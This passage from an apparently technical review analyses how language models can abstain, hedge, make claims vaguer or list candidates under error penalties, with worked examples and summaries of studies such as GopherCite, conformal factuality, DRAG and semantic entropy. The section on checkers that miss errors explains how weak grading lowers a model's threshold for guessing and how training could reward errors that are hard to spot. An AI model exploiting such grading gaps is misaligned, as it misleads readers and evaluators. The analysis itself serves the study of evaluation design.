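The model can state the doubtful step as a condition. Suppose nineteen steps of a proof are each 99.9% certain and step 12 is only 60% certain. The whole proof is sound with probability 0.59, so at a penalty of 3 the model should not present it as finished. The statement "if step 12 holds, the theorem follows" is true with probability 0.98. If that statement earns 0.4 of the credit for a full proof, its expected score is 0.98 × 0.4 − 0.02 × 3, or about 0.34, which is better than abstaining.

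*Audit-of-Understanding* (Abdaljalil, Serpedin and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to school mathematics problems. A model lists the premises that a solution needs, checks whether the question supports each one, and reasons only from those that pass. If a critical premise is missing, the model is prompted to give a conditional answer or explain why no exact answer is possible. A grader limited to right, wrong and abstained would have no category for such a reply.

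### Choosing how much detail to give

Even a question about a single fact can have several true answers. A model asked when someone was born can give the exact date, the year or the decade. The proof relied on the assumption that the only choice is between one best answer and abstaining, which fails when answers differ in value as well as in their probability of being correct.

Suppose an answer that gives the date has a 0.5 probability of being right and earns 1 point if it is. For the year, the probability is 0.7 and a right answer earns 0.6 points. For the decade, the probability is 0.9 and a right answer earns 0.3 points. A wrong answer loses c points at any level of detail.

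| Reply | Expected score | c = 0 | c = 0.5 | c = 1 | c = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 0.5 − 0.5c | **0.50** | 0.25 | 0 | −1.00 |
| Year | 0.42 − 0.3c | 0.42 | **0.27** | 0.12 | −0.48 |
| Decade | 0.27 − 0.1c | 0.27 | 0.22 | **0.17** | −0.03 |
| Abstain | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | **0** |

Giving the date is best when the penalty for a wrong answer is below 0.4, giving the year between 0.4 and 0.75, giving the decade between 0.75 and 2.7, and abstaining above 2.7. A system that could only give the date or abstain would abstain at any penalty above 1, even though giving the decade is better than abstaining up to 2.7.

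Giving the most specific reply that passes the old threshold, c/(1 + c), can lower the expected score. At a penalty of 2, that threshold is 0.67. The year has a 0.7 probability of being right, so it passes, but its expected score is −0.18, while the decade's is 0.07. A correct year earns only 0.6, so its expected score is positive only when its probability is above 2/(0.6 + 2), or 0.77. Goren and colleagues also select the most specific version of a claim that passes a confidence threshold, but they choose the threshold to meet a target error rate. Setting that threshold to c/(1 + c) instead doesn't guarantee the highest expected score.

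The table also assumes that a partly correct reply gets the full penalty. The model has a 20% chance of naming the right year but the wrong day. If that reply scored zero instead, giving the full date would have an expected score of 0.5 − 0.3c and would beat giving only the year at every penalty. Omitting the day is better only if false detail is harmful, or if the evaluator treats it as harmful.

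### The general rule

All these cases follow from one rule. List the possible replies, including abstaining, and the possible states of the world. Give each reply r a payoff U(r, s) in each state s, and weight the payoffs by the probabilities of the states:

expected payoff of r = Σ P(s) × U(r, s), summed over all states s.

The system should choose the reply with the highest expected utility, and abstain only if no other reply does better than abstaining. Chow's rule is the special case in which each reply names one state, with utility 1 if that state is the true one and −c if it is not, and abstaining has utility 0. The system then names the most probable state if that state's probability exceeds c/(1 + c), and otherwise abstains.

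The general rule requires more precise probabilities than Chow's rule, which depends only on whether a probability is above or below the threshold. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) illustrates this with a threshold of 0.8, where it makes no difference whether the probability is above 0.88 or above 0.96. When there are several useful replies, such differences can change which reply is best. In the birth-date example at a penalty of 0.5, the year is best, but if the probability of the exact date were 0.55 instead of 0.5, the date would score 0.33 and beat the year. The loss from choosing wrongly between two nearly equal replies is small, as it is near Chow's threshold.

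The rule also needs a payoff for every kind of reply. Ellinger and Groh (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence*, derive these from how far a reply narrows the possibilities. They start from a range of 1,000 years and give a correct reply the value

log(1,000/width) / log(1,000 × 365),

where the width is the length in years of the period that the reply names. A day is worth 1, a month 0.73, a year 0.54, a decade 0.36 and a century 0.18. An error scores −1 and an abstention 0. With the probabilities from the invented example, the decade is again the best reply at this penalty, with an expected score of 0.22 against 0.08 for the year and 0 for the date.

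The choice of starting range affects the decision. If the reader already knows the century, the range is 100 years and a decade is worth only 0.22. A model that is 90% sure of the decade should then give it only if the penalty for a wrong answer is at most about 2.0, instead of 3.2. The reader's purpose also matters, since someone who wants to send a birthday card gains nothing from a correct year. Ellinger and Groh acknowledge that their payoffs don't account for such differences between contexts.

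Researchers trained four models to choose how detailed an answer to give, using questions about when and where prominent people were born and died. For each training question, they sampled 20 replies from the model and looked for the most specific value that at least 16 of them shared. For example, the replies might disagree about the day but agree on 1879. The model then learned to give that shared value, or to say "I don't know" if the replies had too little in common. The table shows scores per hundred questions about dates. "One fixed level" means reducing every more detailed reply to the single level, such as the year, that scored best on the test itself.

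| Model | Before training | Prompt asking for suitable detail | One fixed level | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5-1.2B | −73.5 | −74.4 | 3.4 | 3.5 |
| Ministral 3 3B | −23.8 | −20.4 | 15.0 | 29.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 20.0 | 21.6 | 29.3 | 37.5 |
| Gemma 4 31B | −2.6 | 7.4 | 29.9 | 15.5 |

Training improved all four scores, while the prompt changed most of them little. But making every reply vaguer would have produced much of the same gain. For dates, only Ministral clearly beat the fixed level of detail, and Gemma did clearly worse. Three other sets of questions give better evidence that the models matched the detail to their knowledge. In all three, every trained model made its replies vaguer more often on questions where the original model had been unsure.

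The benefit of training depends on the penalty for errors, as the general rule implies. With no penalty, Qwen scores 59.0 on dates before training and 57.0 after it. At a penalty of 3, its scores would be about −58 and −1.5, based on its published results, so the trained version is much better but still slightly worse than always abstaining. Ministral's trained version would score about 9 at that penalty. The requirement that 16 of 20 replies agree never changed, so the training did not adjust the level of detail to different penalties.

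### Hedges and lists of candidates

A model can also keep the detail and add a hedge, such as "probably 14 March". The grading instructions in *SimpleQA Verified* count this as an answer, so "probably" doesn't affect the score. But a reader may check a hedged date before relying on it.

An evaluator that treats a hedged answer as a separate kind of reply must score it separately. Suppose that the penalty for a wrong plain answer is 3, and that a hedged answer earns 0.8 if right, because checking takes time, and loses 1.5 if wrong, because checking catches some errors. At confidence p, the plain answer is worth 4p − 3 on average and the hedged one 2.3p − 1.5. The model then needs two thresholds. It should abstain below 65% confidence, hedge between 65% and 88%, and answer plainly above 88%. A correct hedged answer must earn less than a correct plain one, or the model should hedge every answer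 and the hedge would give the reader no information.

Ellinger and Groh add that a hedge can be ambiguous. "Probably March 10, 1879" leaves open whether the day, the month or the year is in doubt. A numerical probability for each part would make this clear, but Kalai and colleagues note that stating probabilities can sound unnatural, as in their example of someone who says they are "1/365 certain" of a birthday.

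Listing several candidates is another way to be less specific, and it has a precedent in character recognition, the field in which Chow worked. Suppose a machine reading a handwritten digit gives a probability of 0.48 to 4 and 0.45 to 9. At a threshold of 0.75, Chow's rule rejects the digit, even though the other eight digits have a combined probability of only 0.07. *Comparison of class-selective rejection rules for OCR* (Ha, 1997) describes a rule that rejects only the unlikely classes. It selects every class whose probability exceeds a threshold, or the most probable class if none does. With a threshold of 0.1, the machine would report "4 or 9".

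This rule gives the lowest error rate for any given average number of selected classes. The reason is much the same as for Chow's rule. Adding a class to the list raises the chance of including the true one by that class's probability. If each extra class carries a fixed penalty, it is worth adding when its probability exceeds that penalty. In Ha's tests on handwritten numerals, the rule did better than two rules of thumb.

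The penalty for lengthening a list need not be fixed. *Efficient Set-Valued Prediction in Multi-Class Classification* (Mortier, Wydmuch and colleagues, 2019) gives a list of s candidates a credit g(s) if it contains the correct answer and nothing otherwise. The best list of length s contains the s most probable candidates, so a system only has to compare one list per length. The best list overall therefore always includes the most probable candidate, as *Compact set-valued deep ensembling in multi-class classification* (2026) also notes.

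Mortier and colleagues show that a list of s candidates can beat the single best answer only if g(s), the credit for a list that contains the correct answer, is greater than 1/s. The list is at most s times as likely to be correct as the best answer alone, so a credit of 1/s or less cancels the advantage. If ten candidates each have a probability of 0.1, naming all ten for a credit of 1/10 scores 0.1 on average, the same as naming one for full credit.

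Their payoffs include no penalty for a miss. Adding one favors lists over single answers, because lists miss less often. Suppose that candidate A has a probability of 0.5 and candidate B 0.35, and that a list of two earns half a point if it contains the right answer. Without a penalty, the expected score is 0.5 for A alone and 0.43 for "A or B". With a penalty of 1, A alone scores 0, while the list scores 0.85 × 0.5 − 0.15, or 0.28. If abstaining scores 0, the list is the best of the three options at penalties between about 0.2 and 2.8.

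Abstaining can be seen as listing every possible answer. Mortier and colleagues use this idea to define a family of payoffs in which credit falls gradually from 1 for a single answer to some lower value for the full list. If every list of two or more answers earns that lower value, a shorter list has no advantage over the full one, so the only choice left is between giving a single answer and abstaining.

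Current tests rarely give credit for a list of possible answers. On *SimpleQA Verified*, listing candidates without choosing one scores no higher than abstaining. Ellinger and Groh also could not score "either A or B" replies, though they acknowledge that such replies can contain useful partial information.

### No fixed event called "right"

The proof also depends on "the answer is right" being a definite event with a probability. In free text it often is not, most simply because the same answer can be worded in several ways. Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 0.30 to "Boston", 0.25 to "New York City", 0.25 to "NYC" and 0.20 to "New York". "Boston" is the most probable wording, even though the three names for New York total 0.70. With a penalty of 1, the threshold is 0.5, so a system that scores each wording separately would abstain, while one that groups wordings by meaning would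 answer New York.

Kalai and colleagues observe that an auditor can avoid adding up the probabilities of every phrasing by comparing a model's accuracy and error rates at different stated thresholds. The grader still has to recognise paraphrases, and the model still has to combine their probabilities in some form to decide well whether to answer.

Some questions have several valid answers. Asked to name a river in Europe, a model might output "the Danube" half the time and "the Rhine" the other half. Each answer has a probability of 0.5 but is almost certain to be acceptable. The probabilities of being right can therefore add up to more than 1, which can't happen with Chow's classes because they exclude one another. A system that abstained whenever two of its answers named different things would fail to answer an easy question.

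A question can be ambiguous. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a user who asks about phones, meaning land lines, and gets an answer about cellphones. The reply may be entirely true but still wrong for that user. They exclude such cases from their definition of an error because a grader can't judge them from the prompt and reply alone.

Suppose that 60% of the people who ask this question mean cellphones and 40% mean land lines, and that the model has a 95% chance of being right about either. An answer about cellphones serves the user with probability 0.57. With a penalty of 3, its expected score is 0.57 − 0.43 × 3 = −0.72, so under the old rule the model should abstain. But if the model first asks which kind of phone the user means, the expected score is 0.95 − 0.05 × 3 − 0.1 = 0.70, after subtracting 0.1 for the delay. Abstaining is a poor choice here because the model would probably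 answer correctly once the user clarified the question. Improving the model's accuracy about phones would not help much either, since even a perfect answer about cellphones would suit only 60% of users.

Errors can also differ in harm, as in the earlier elevator example, so one question can have two thresholds. Suppose someone asks whether a mushroom is edible. A right answer earns 1 point, wrongly calling it poisonous loses 1, and wrongly calling it edible loses 99. The model should say "edible" only if it is more than 99% sure, but "poisonous" if it is more than 50% sure. If the probability that the mushroom is edible is between 50% and 99%, it should abstain. A single threshold of 50% would be dangerous, and one of 99% would withhold most useful warnings. *What are the Differences between Bayesian Classifiers and Mutual-Information Classifiers?* (2011) extends Chow's rule to general penalties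 of this kind, provided that an error is penalized more than a rejection and a rejection more than a correct decision.

For numerical answers, the evaluator must choose how close an answer has to be to count as right. If a model estimates a city's population at 1.02 million and the true figure is 1 million, the answer is right with a 5% margin and wrong with a 1% margin. The model's probability of being right therefore depends on the margin as well as on its knowledge. An evaluator can avoid choosing a margin by making the penalty grow with the size of the error, which again requires the general rule.

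### When the checker misses errors

So far, every error has received its penalty. In practice, a grader or a reader has to notice the error first, and open-ended answers are harder to check than names and dates. Let d now stand for the probability that the checker catches an error (it is unrelated to Chow's d). If an uncaught error earns 1 point, like a right answer, the expected score of answering is

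p + (1 − p)[(1 − d) − dc] = 1 − (1 − p)d(1 + c).

This is above 0 when

p > 1 − 1/(d(1 + c)).

With perfect checking, d is 1 and the formula gives the usual threshold, c/(1 + c). As checking gets worse, the threshold falls:

| Share of errors caught | Threshold at c = 3 | Penalty needed to keep the threshold at 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.75 | 3 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 7 |
| 25% | 0 | 15 |

At a penalty of 3, if the checker catches only a quarter of the errors, guessing is at least as good as abstaining on every question. The stated penalty is the same in each row, but training a model on each row's scores would produce very different policies.

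The lower threshold gives the best expected score, but it isn't best for the reader. Suppose the checker catches half the errors and the model's answer has a 60% chance of being correct. The expected score for answering is 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 × 4 = 0.2, so the model should answer to maximize its score. But if every error does 3 points of harm, noticed or not, the reader's average result is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6. An unnoticed error may even do more harm than a corrected one.

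An evaluator who knows d can compensate by raising the penalty from c to (1 + c)/d − 1, as in the last column. This works only if d is the same for all questions. If a checker catches every error about famous people but only a quarter of errors about obscure people, the threshold at a penalty of 3 is 0.75 for the first group and 0 for the second. The model then has the strongest incentive to guess about obscure people, whom it probably knows least about. Training could lower d further by rewarding errors that are hard to spot.

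Checkers also reject right answers, as exact-match grading does when a correct reply uses different words. If f is the probability of this and is smaller than d, the threshold becomes

(d − 1/(1 + c)) / (d − f).

High penalties require very reliable graders. With a penalty of 3 for wrong answers, a grader that catches every error but rejects 10% of right answers raises the confidence threshold for answering from 0.75 to 0.83. With a penalty of 9, the same grader raises it from 0.9 to 1, so answering never beats abstaining, even for a model that is certain.

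Abdaljalil and colleagues analyze premise checking with two error rates, one for rejecting supported premises and one for accepting unsupported ones. Accepting unsupported premises is a more serious problem in long arguments. If a checker misses 10% of unsupported premises and a solution contains five of them, the chance that it misses at least one is 41%, assuming the misses are independent.

### Right, wrong and abstained as an approximation

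In a passage of their preprint headed "A false trichotomy", Kalai and colleagues call the categories of correct, incorrect and "I don't know" incomplete, and acknowledge that their framework ignores differences in the size of errors and the degree of uncertainty. They list hedging, leaving out details and asking questions as other ways to signal uncertainty. In the later *Nature* article, they describe the three-way division as "deliberately simple" and say it would be desirable for evaluations to handle phrases such as "I would guess".

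They defend this approach on practical grounds. The statistical ideal, they write in the preprint, might be to score each reply exactly as the eventual user would value it, but a stated confidence threshold is objective and easy to add to an existing test. They argue that, unlike a false dichotomy of right and wrong, a false trichotomy at least offers the option of saying "I don't know".

This defence is strong for short factual questions, where most replies fall into the three categories and the usual alternative is binary grading. It is weaker for biographies and explanations, where a test that allows only a full answer or an abstention can lead a model to abstain when a shorter or vaguer reply would serve the reader better. In the birth-date example, with a penalty of 2, a test that accepts only the exact date gives the model no credit for naming the decade, even though it is 90% sure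 of it.

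## Tests of abstention within long answers

A system that is unsure of some claims in a paragraph can withhold the whole paragraph, delete those claims, make them vaguer, or state how sure it is of them. Researchers have tested all four options, but they usually start from a target error rate or a confidence-score cut-off rather than the penalty for an error.

### Withholding the whole answer

DeepMind's GopherCite applied an external threshold to explanations as well as short facts. Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022), in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, trained a model with 280 billion parameters to answer from Google Search results and to back each answer with a verbatim quote. They also trained a smaller "reward model" on 33,242 pairs of answers rated by people, to predict which answer a person would prefer. GopherCite writes up to 64 candidate answers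 to a question and selects the one the reward model scores highest. If that score is below a fixed cut-off, the system replies "I don't know".

Paid raters counted an answer as good if it was a plausible reply and the quote was enough to convince them that it was true. The best versions of the system gave good answers to 80% of 115 factual questions and to 67% of 121 questions from ELI5, a collection of Reddit questions that ask for explanations. When the system abstained on about 30% of the questions, these shares rose to about 90% and 80%. Using the reward score to choose which answers to withhold worked better than using the probability that the model assigned to its own text.

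Abstaining removed about 17 good answers and 13 bad ones per hundred factual questions, which is worthwhile if the penalty for a bad answer is above about 1.3. For the explanations, it removed about 11 good answers and 19 bad ones, so a penalty of about 0.6 was enough. These break-even points are rough because the original percentages have margins of error of 6 or 7 points.

A quote can support a false answer. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, raters found 59.3% of GopherCite's answers plausible and supported, but only 22.2% truthful and informative. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, the system answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan. Menick and colleagues point out that few web pages state that Red Bull cannot make wings grow, so the system would have had little to quote in support of a true answer. Raising the cut-off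 would not reliably remove such errors, because the reward model was trained on people's judgments of the quote.

### Deleting doubtful claims

Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, delete individual claims from an answer, so that a biography with one doubtful date can be given without that date instead of being withheld. GPT-4 writes an answer, splits it into claims and gives each claim a score. The system drops every claim that scores below a cut-off, and GPT-4 merges the rest into a new text. In the best-performing version, the score is the number of times the claim appears in five further answers to the same question.

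The researchers set the cut-off using a separate set of graded answers. For each one, they find the lowest cut-off that would have removed every false claim. If they have 19 graded answers and want 80% of new answers to contain no false claim, they sort the 19 cut-offs from lowest to highest and use the 16th. In general, with n graded answers and a permitted error rate of α, they use the cut-off at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

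The method works because, when a new question is drawn in the same way as the graded ones, the cut-off its answer needs is equally likely to fall in any of the 20 places in the combined ranking. In 16 of those places, it is no higher than the chosen cut-off, so the system removes every false claim. This argument is called conformal prediction, and it requires no assumption about how well the model's scores predict which claims are true. Even random scores would meet the target, but the system would have to delete far more text.

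The guarantee is an average over questions, so a system can meet it while doing much worse on some kinds of question than on others. If three-quarters of the questions are about famous people and 90% of those answers are free of errors, the system meets an 80% target even if only half of its answers about obscure people are error-free. Cherian and colleagues (2024) address this with guarantees that hold across groups of prompts, according to *Conformal Policy Control* (2026). The guarantee is also an average over the sets of graded answers that could be used to choose the cut-off, so an unlucky set can give a cut-off that is too low. When Mohri and Hashimoto repeatedly split their 50 graded answers per dataset in half, the share of error-free answers varied with a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points.

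An answer with no claims left also counts as correct. A system that deletes everything from half of its answers, and leaves a false claim in 40% of the others, still meets an 80% target. Only 60% of the answers that still contain claims are free of errors. The guarantee therefore differs from the limit Franc and colleagues studied, which applies to errors among released answers.

Mohri and Hashimoto graded the claims themselves, using Google, and counted unverifiable claims as errors. The table gives approximate results with the frequency score.

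| Questions | Error-free answers before | Error-free answers after | Claims removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 25–30% | 80% | half |
| NaturalQuestions | 78% | 93% | a quarter |
| MATH | 75% | 90% | a tenth |

The share of claims removed is a crude measure of what the reader loses. When asked about John Estes, GPT-4 listed four people with that name and said it needed more information to identify the right one. Filtering left only the blues guitarist Sleepy John Estes. Every remaining claim may be true, but a reader looking for the American football player of the same name would not learn that he exists.

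Deleting a step from a mathematical solution leaves a gap, so *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) extends the method to require that the remaining claims be coherent as well as factual.

Later work applies the filter to systems that look up evidence before answering. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) tests it on systems that search in several rounds, and *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers* (2026) tests it on agents that decide what to retrieve and when to stop. With stricter targets, the agents gave fewer answers that contained any claims, but the evidence fully supported a larger share of those answers. This share excludes empty answers, so it is more informative than the original guarantee, but it still measures agreement with the retrieved text, which can be wrong.

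*Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (2025) drops the assumption that new questions resemble the graded ones. Its method, ExAUL, treats each claim as a separate decision and learns from feedback as the claims arrive. In a test on 3,528 claims from 987 short passages, ExAUL kept the error rate for claims below its 30% target but retained only 31.8% of the claims. The same small model, GPT-5.4-nano, wrote the passages, extracted the claims and labeled them as factual or not. The test also left out claims that the model labeled unverifiable, which Mohri and Hashimoto would have counted as errors.

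### Making doubtful claims vaguer

Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap*, asked ChatGPT several times when the economist Mark Bils was born. Its answers fell in March, May and August, but all were in 1958, the correct year. Their method, DRAG, samples several answers and asks a model to state what they have in common, or to reply "I don't know" if they share nothing meaningful.

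To test it, the researchers added less specific answers to 12,452 questions about people, places and works, so that a question about a birthplace might accept the town, the county or the country. A program marked replies by word overlap with these answers. They checked about 1% of the questions by hand and found every added answer correct, though some were trivial or no less specific than the answer before.

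Google's PaLM 2-M got about half the questions wrong when it answered in the usual way. Letting it say "I don't know" and using DRAG each reduced errors to between 35% and 37%. With the option to abstain, the model left about 20% of the questions unanswered and gave a correct but less specific answer to 5%. With DRAG, it left 7% unanswered and gave a correct but less specific answer to 20%. Because the error rates were almost the same, the size of the penalty for an error hardly affects which method is better. DRAG is better as long as a less specific answer is worth noticeably more than no answer.

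Vague answers are also easier to guess. Yona and colleagues note that a model can guess "Russia" as a birthplace from a Russian-sounding name. Their informativeness score gives 0 to both a wrong answer and an abstention, so on that measure a guess never scores worse than abstaining.

Ellinger and Groh later trained models to choose the level of detail in short answers. Goren and colleagues extended the idea to biographies and other long texts. In their method, a model splits its own text into claims and assigns a confidence level to each. For every claim below a cut-off, it writes a series of vaguer versions and rates those too. The system keeps the most specific version above the cut-off, or drops the claim if there is none. The model then rewrites the text.

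One study tested five models, including GPT-5.2 and two open models from OpenAI, on 183 biographies and 76 questions on other subjects. Making doubtful claims vaguer led to fewer errors than deleting them when both methods kept the same amount of information. A summary measure of the error rate was 21% lower on average for the biographies and 13% lower for the other questions. Writing an ordered series of versions of each doubtful claim lowered the measure by only another 7% or 8% compared with letting the model rewrite the claim freely.

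The model gpt-oss-120b, one of the five under test, also checked whether each claim was correct by searching Wikipedia. Goren and colleagues compared its verdicts with 500 hand-assigned labels. Of the claims it accepted, 92% were correct, and it accepted 91% of the correct claims. This is good agreement, but a claim also counted as an error when the search found no evidence, so part of the gain may come from vague claims being easier to confirm.

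They also tested whether the vaguer texts were more useful. In three runs, GPT-5.6 Sol compared 100 pairs of original and revised answers without being told which was which.

| Model that wrote the answers | Revised answer preferred | Tie | Original preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 3 | 5 | 12 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 18 | 2 | 0 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 15 | 4 | 1 |
| Qwen3-30B Thinking | 12 | 3 | 5 |
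| Qwen3-4B Thinking | 10 | 7 | 3 |

The judges preferred the revised answers for the four open models but the original answers for GPT-5.2, even though GPT-5.2 had the largest reduction in errors relative to deletion on the biographies, at 36%. A better trade-off between error and information therefore does not guarantee a more useful text. In many of the pairs where the judges preferred GPT-5.2's original answer, it was about as accurate as the revised one and more detailed. There were only 20 pairs per model, and one human annotator checked 30 of the 100, agreeing with the majority of the model's verdicts on 25.

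Outside factual writing, the method can remove what makes an answer useful. One sample prompt was a question about why a friend had not replied for three days after a small argument. The original reply was that the friend might be upset, overwhelmed or busy. At a cut-off of 75, the method changed this to "Your friend may be experiencing an emotion."

### Stating how sure the text is

A model can keep a doubtful claim and tell the reader how likely it is to be true. In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, Band, Li and colleagues (2024) judge such a text by its effect on readers, who use it to assign a probability to each possible answer to a related question. The model is linguistically calibrated if these probabilities match how often the answers are right.

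Llama 2 7B, a small open model, was trained in two stages. In the first, it wrote many paragraphs on the same subject, and a stronger model summarised them in one paragraph that stated a level of confidence in each claim, based on how often the claim appeared. Llama then learned to write such summaries itself. The second stage used reinforcement learning, and the reward was the logarithm of the probability that a simulated reader gave to the correct answer.

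An invented medical example shows the incentive. Suppose that the patient has condition B:

| What the text conveys | Reader's probability for B | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 60% for A, 30% for B | 30% | −1.20 |
| Nothing, so the reader treats ten conditions as equally likely | 10% | −2.30 |
| Near certainty that it is A | 1% | −4.61 |

Hedged text gets a higher reward than silence, and silence gets a higher reward than a confident error. Unlike the log-score reward described earlier, this reward does not favour deliberate errors, because it depends on the probability of the correct answer, and ruling out an absurd answer barely raises that probability.

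Band and colleagues report that the trained model was significantly better calibrated than models trained for factuality, with similar accuracy, whether the readers were humans or language models. The improvement carried over to scientific and biomedical questions and to biographies, which were not part of the training.

The method needs no preset penalty, because each reader can apply their own to the probabilities. But Band and colleagues measured the readers' forecasts rather than the results of the readers' decisions, because they considered those results too hard to collect. The reward also depends on only one question per text. A false claim unrelated to that question does not lower the reward, so good forecasts do not show that the rest of the text is reliable.

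*LoVeC* (2025) also uses reinforcement learning but has the model write a numerical confidence beside each statement. A program can compare these numbers with a threshold directly, which is harder with phrases such as "fairly sure".

### Estimating confidence over meanings

Deleting claims or making them vaguer requires a confidence score, and the probability of the exact wording is a poor one because the same answer can take many forms. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, measure uncertainty over meanings instead. They sample ten answers to a question and put two answers in the same group if each implies the other. If P is the probability of a group, the semantic entropy is

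−Σ P log P, summed over all groups.

Semantic entropy is 0 when all the answers mean the same thing and rises as their meanings diverge. In the earlier example of "Boston" and three names for New York, treating the four wordings as different answers gives an entropy of 1.38, while grouping them by meaning gives 0.61.

Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on sentence-length answers from six open models to five sets of questions. A randomly chosen wrong answer had higher semantic entropy than a randomly chosen right one about 79% of the time. The figure was 69% for entropy over wordings and 70% for asking the model whether its answer was true. The researchers used an automatic check to classify answers as right or wrong, and compared the results with human judgments.

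To test longer texts, the researchers had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people and labelled 150 claims from them by hand. For each claim, a model wrote questions that the claim could answer. GPT-4 then answered each question three times, and the researchers calculated the entropy of these answers together with the original claim. This score identified false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true.

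Entropy measures how much the answers disagree, not whether they support the claim. If two of the three new answers agree with the claim and one does not, there are groups of three and one, and the entropy is 0.56. If all three new answers agree with each other and contradict the claim, the group sizes and entropy are the same, but the claim is much more doubtful. Mohri and Hashimoto's frequency score would separate the two cases because it counts only the answers that contain the claim.

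*Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) describes a version in which the problem is worse. This version compares a claim with 25 other texts from the same model and sorts the texts by whether they imply the claim, contradict it or do neither. If all 25 contradict the claim, they form a single group and the entropy is 0, which should indicate the least doubt.

Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that semantic entropy also misses errors a model makes consistently, such as misconceptions it learned in training. And the entropy can be too high when answers differ only in detail. A model asked when BSkyB's digital service was launched sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The method put these in separate groups and flagged the answer as unreliable, although DRAG could have returned the year they had in common.

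Sampling many answers takes a lot of compute. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) uses a Bayesian estimate of semantic entropy that needs 41% fewer samples on average for the same performance. A developer still needs graded examples to convert the entropy into a probability that can be compared with c/(1 + c).

### Penalties, usefulness and judges

| Method | What the developer sets | Measure of usefulness | Who judged correctness |
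|---|---|---|---|
| GopherCite | Cut-off on a reward score | Whether the reply is plausible | Paid raters |
| Conformal factuality | Permitted share of answers with an error | Share of claims kept | The researchers |
| DRAG | Number and variety of samples | Credit that falls as answers get vaguer | A word-matching program |
| Vaguer claims in long texts | Cut-off on confidence, or a target error rate | Information kept, and preference between pairs | A model, partly checked by people |
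| Linguistic calibration | No cut-off | Quality of readers' forecasts | People and models |
| Semantic entropy | Cut-off on entropy | Share of questions answered | A program, and the researchers for biographies |

None of these experiments tested how a model's long answers change when the stated penalty for false claims changes. Goren and colleagues came closest when they put different confidence thresholds in prompts that asked a model to leave out or soften uncertain details. Changing the threshold in the prompt did not produce a meaningful trade-off between errors and information, much as Moon found for short answers, but applying the threshold outside the prompt did.

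Setting a target error rate does not remove the need to choose a penalty for errors, as a rough re-scoring of Mohri and Hashimoto's results shows. Suppose an answer with no errors scores the share of its original claims that it keeps, and an answer with any error scores −c. On NaturalQuestions, the original answers score about 0.78 − 0.22c and the filtered ones about 0.70 − 0.07c, so filtering improves the score only when c is above about 0.5. On the biographies, the filtered versions score about 0.40 − 0.20c, which is better than the originals at any penalty. But when c is above 2, they score worse than abstaining on every biography, even though they meet their target of 80% error-free answers.
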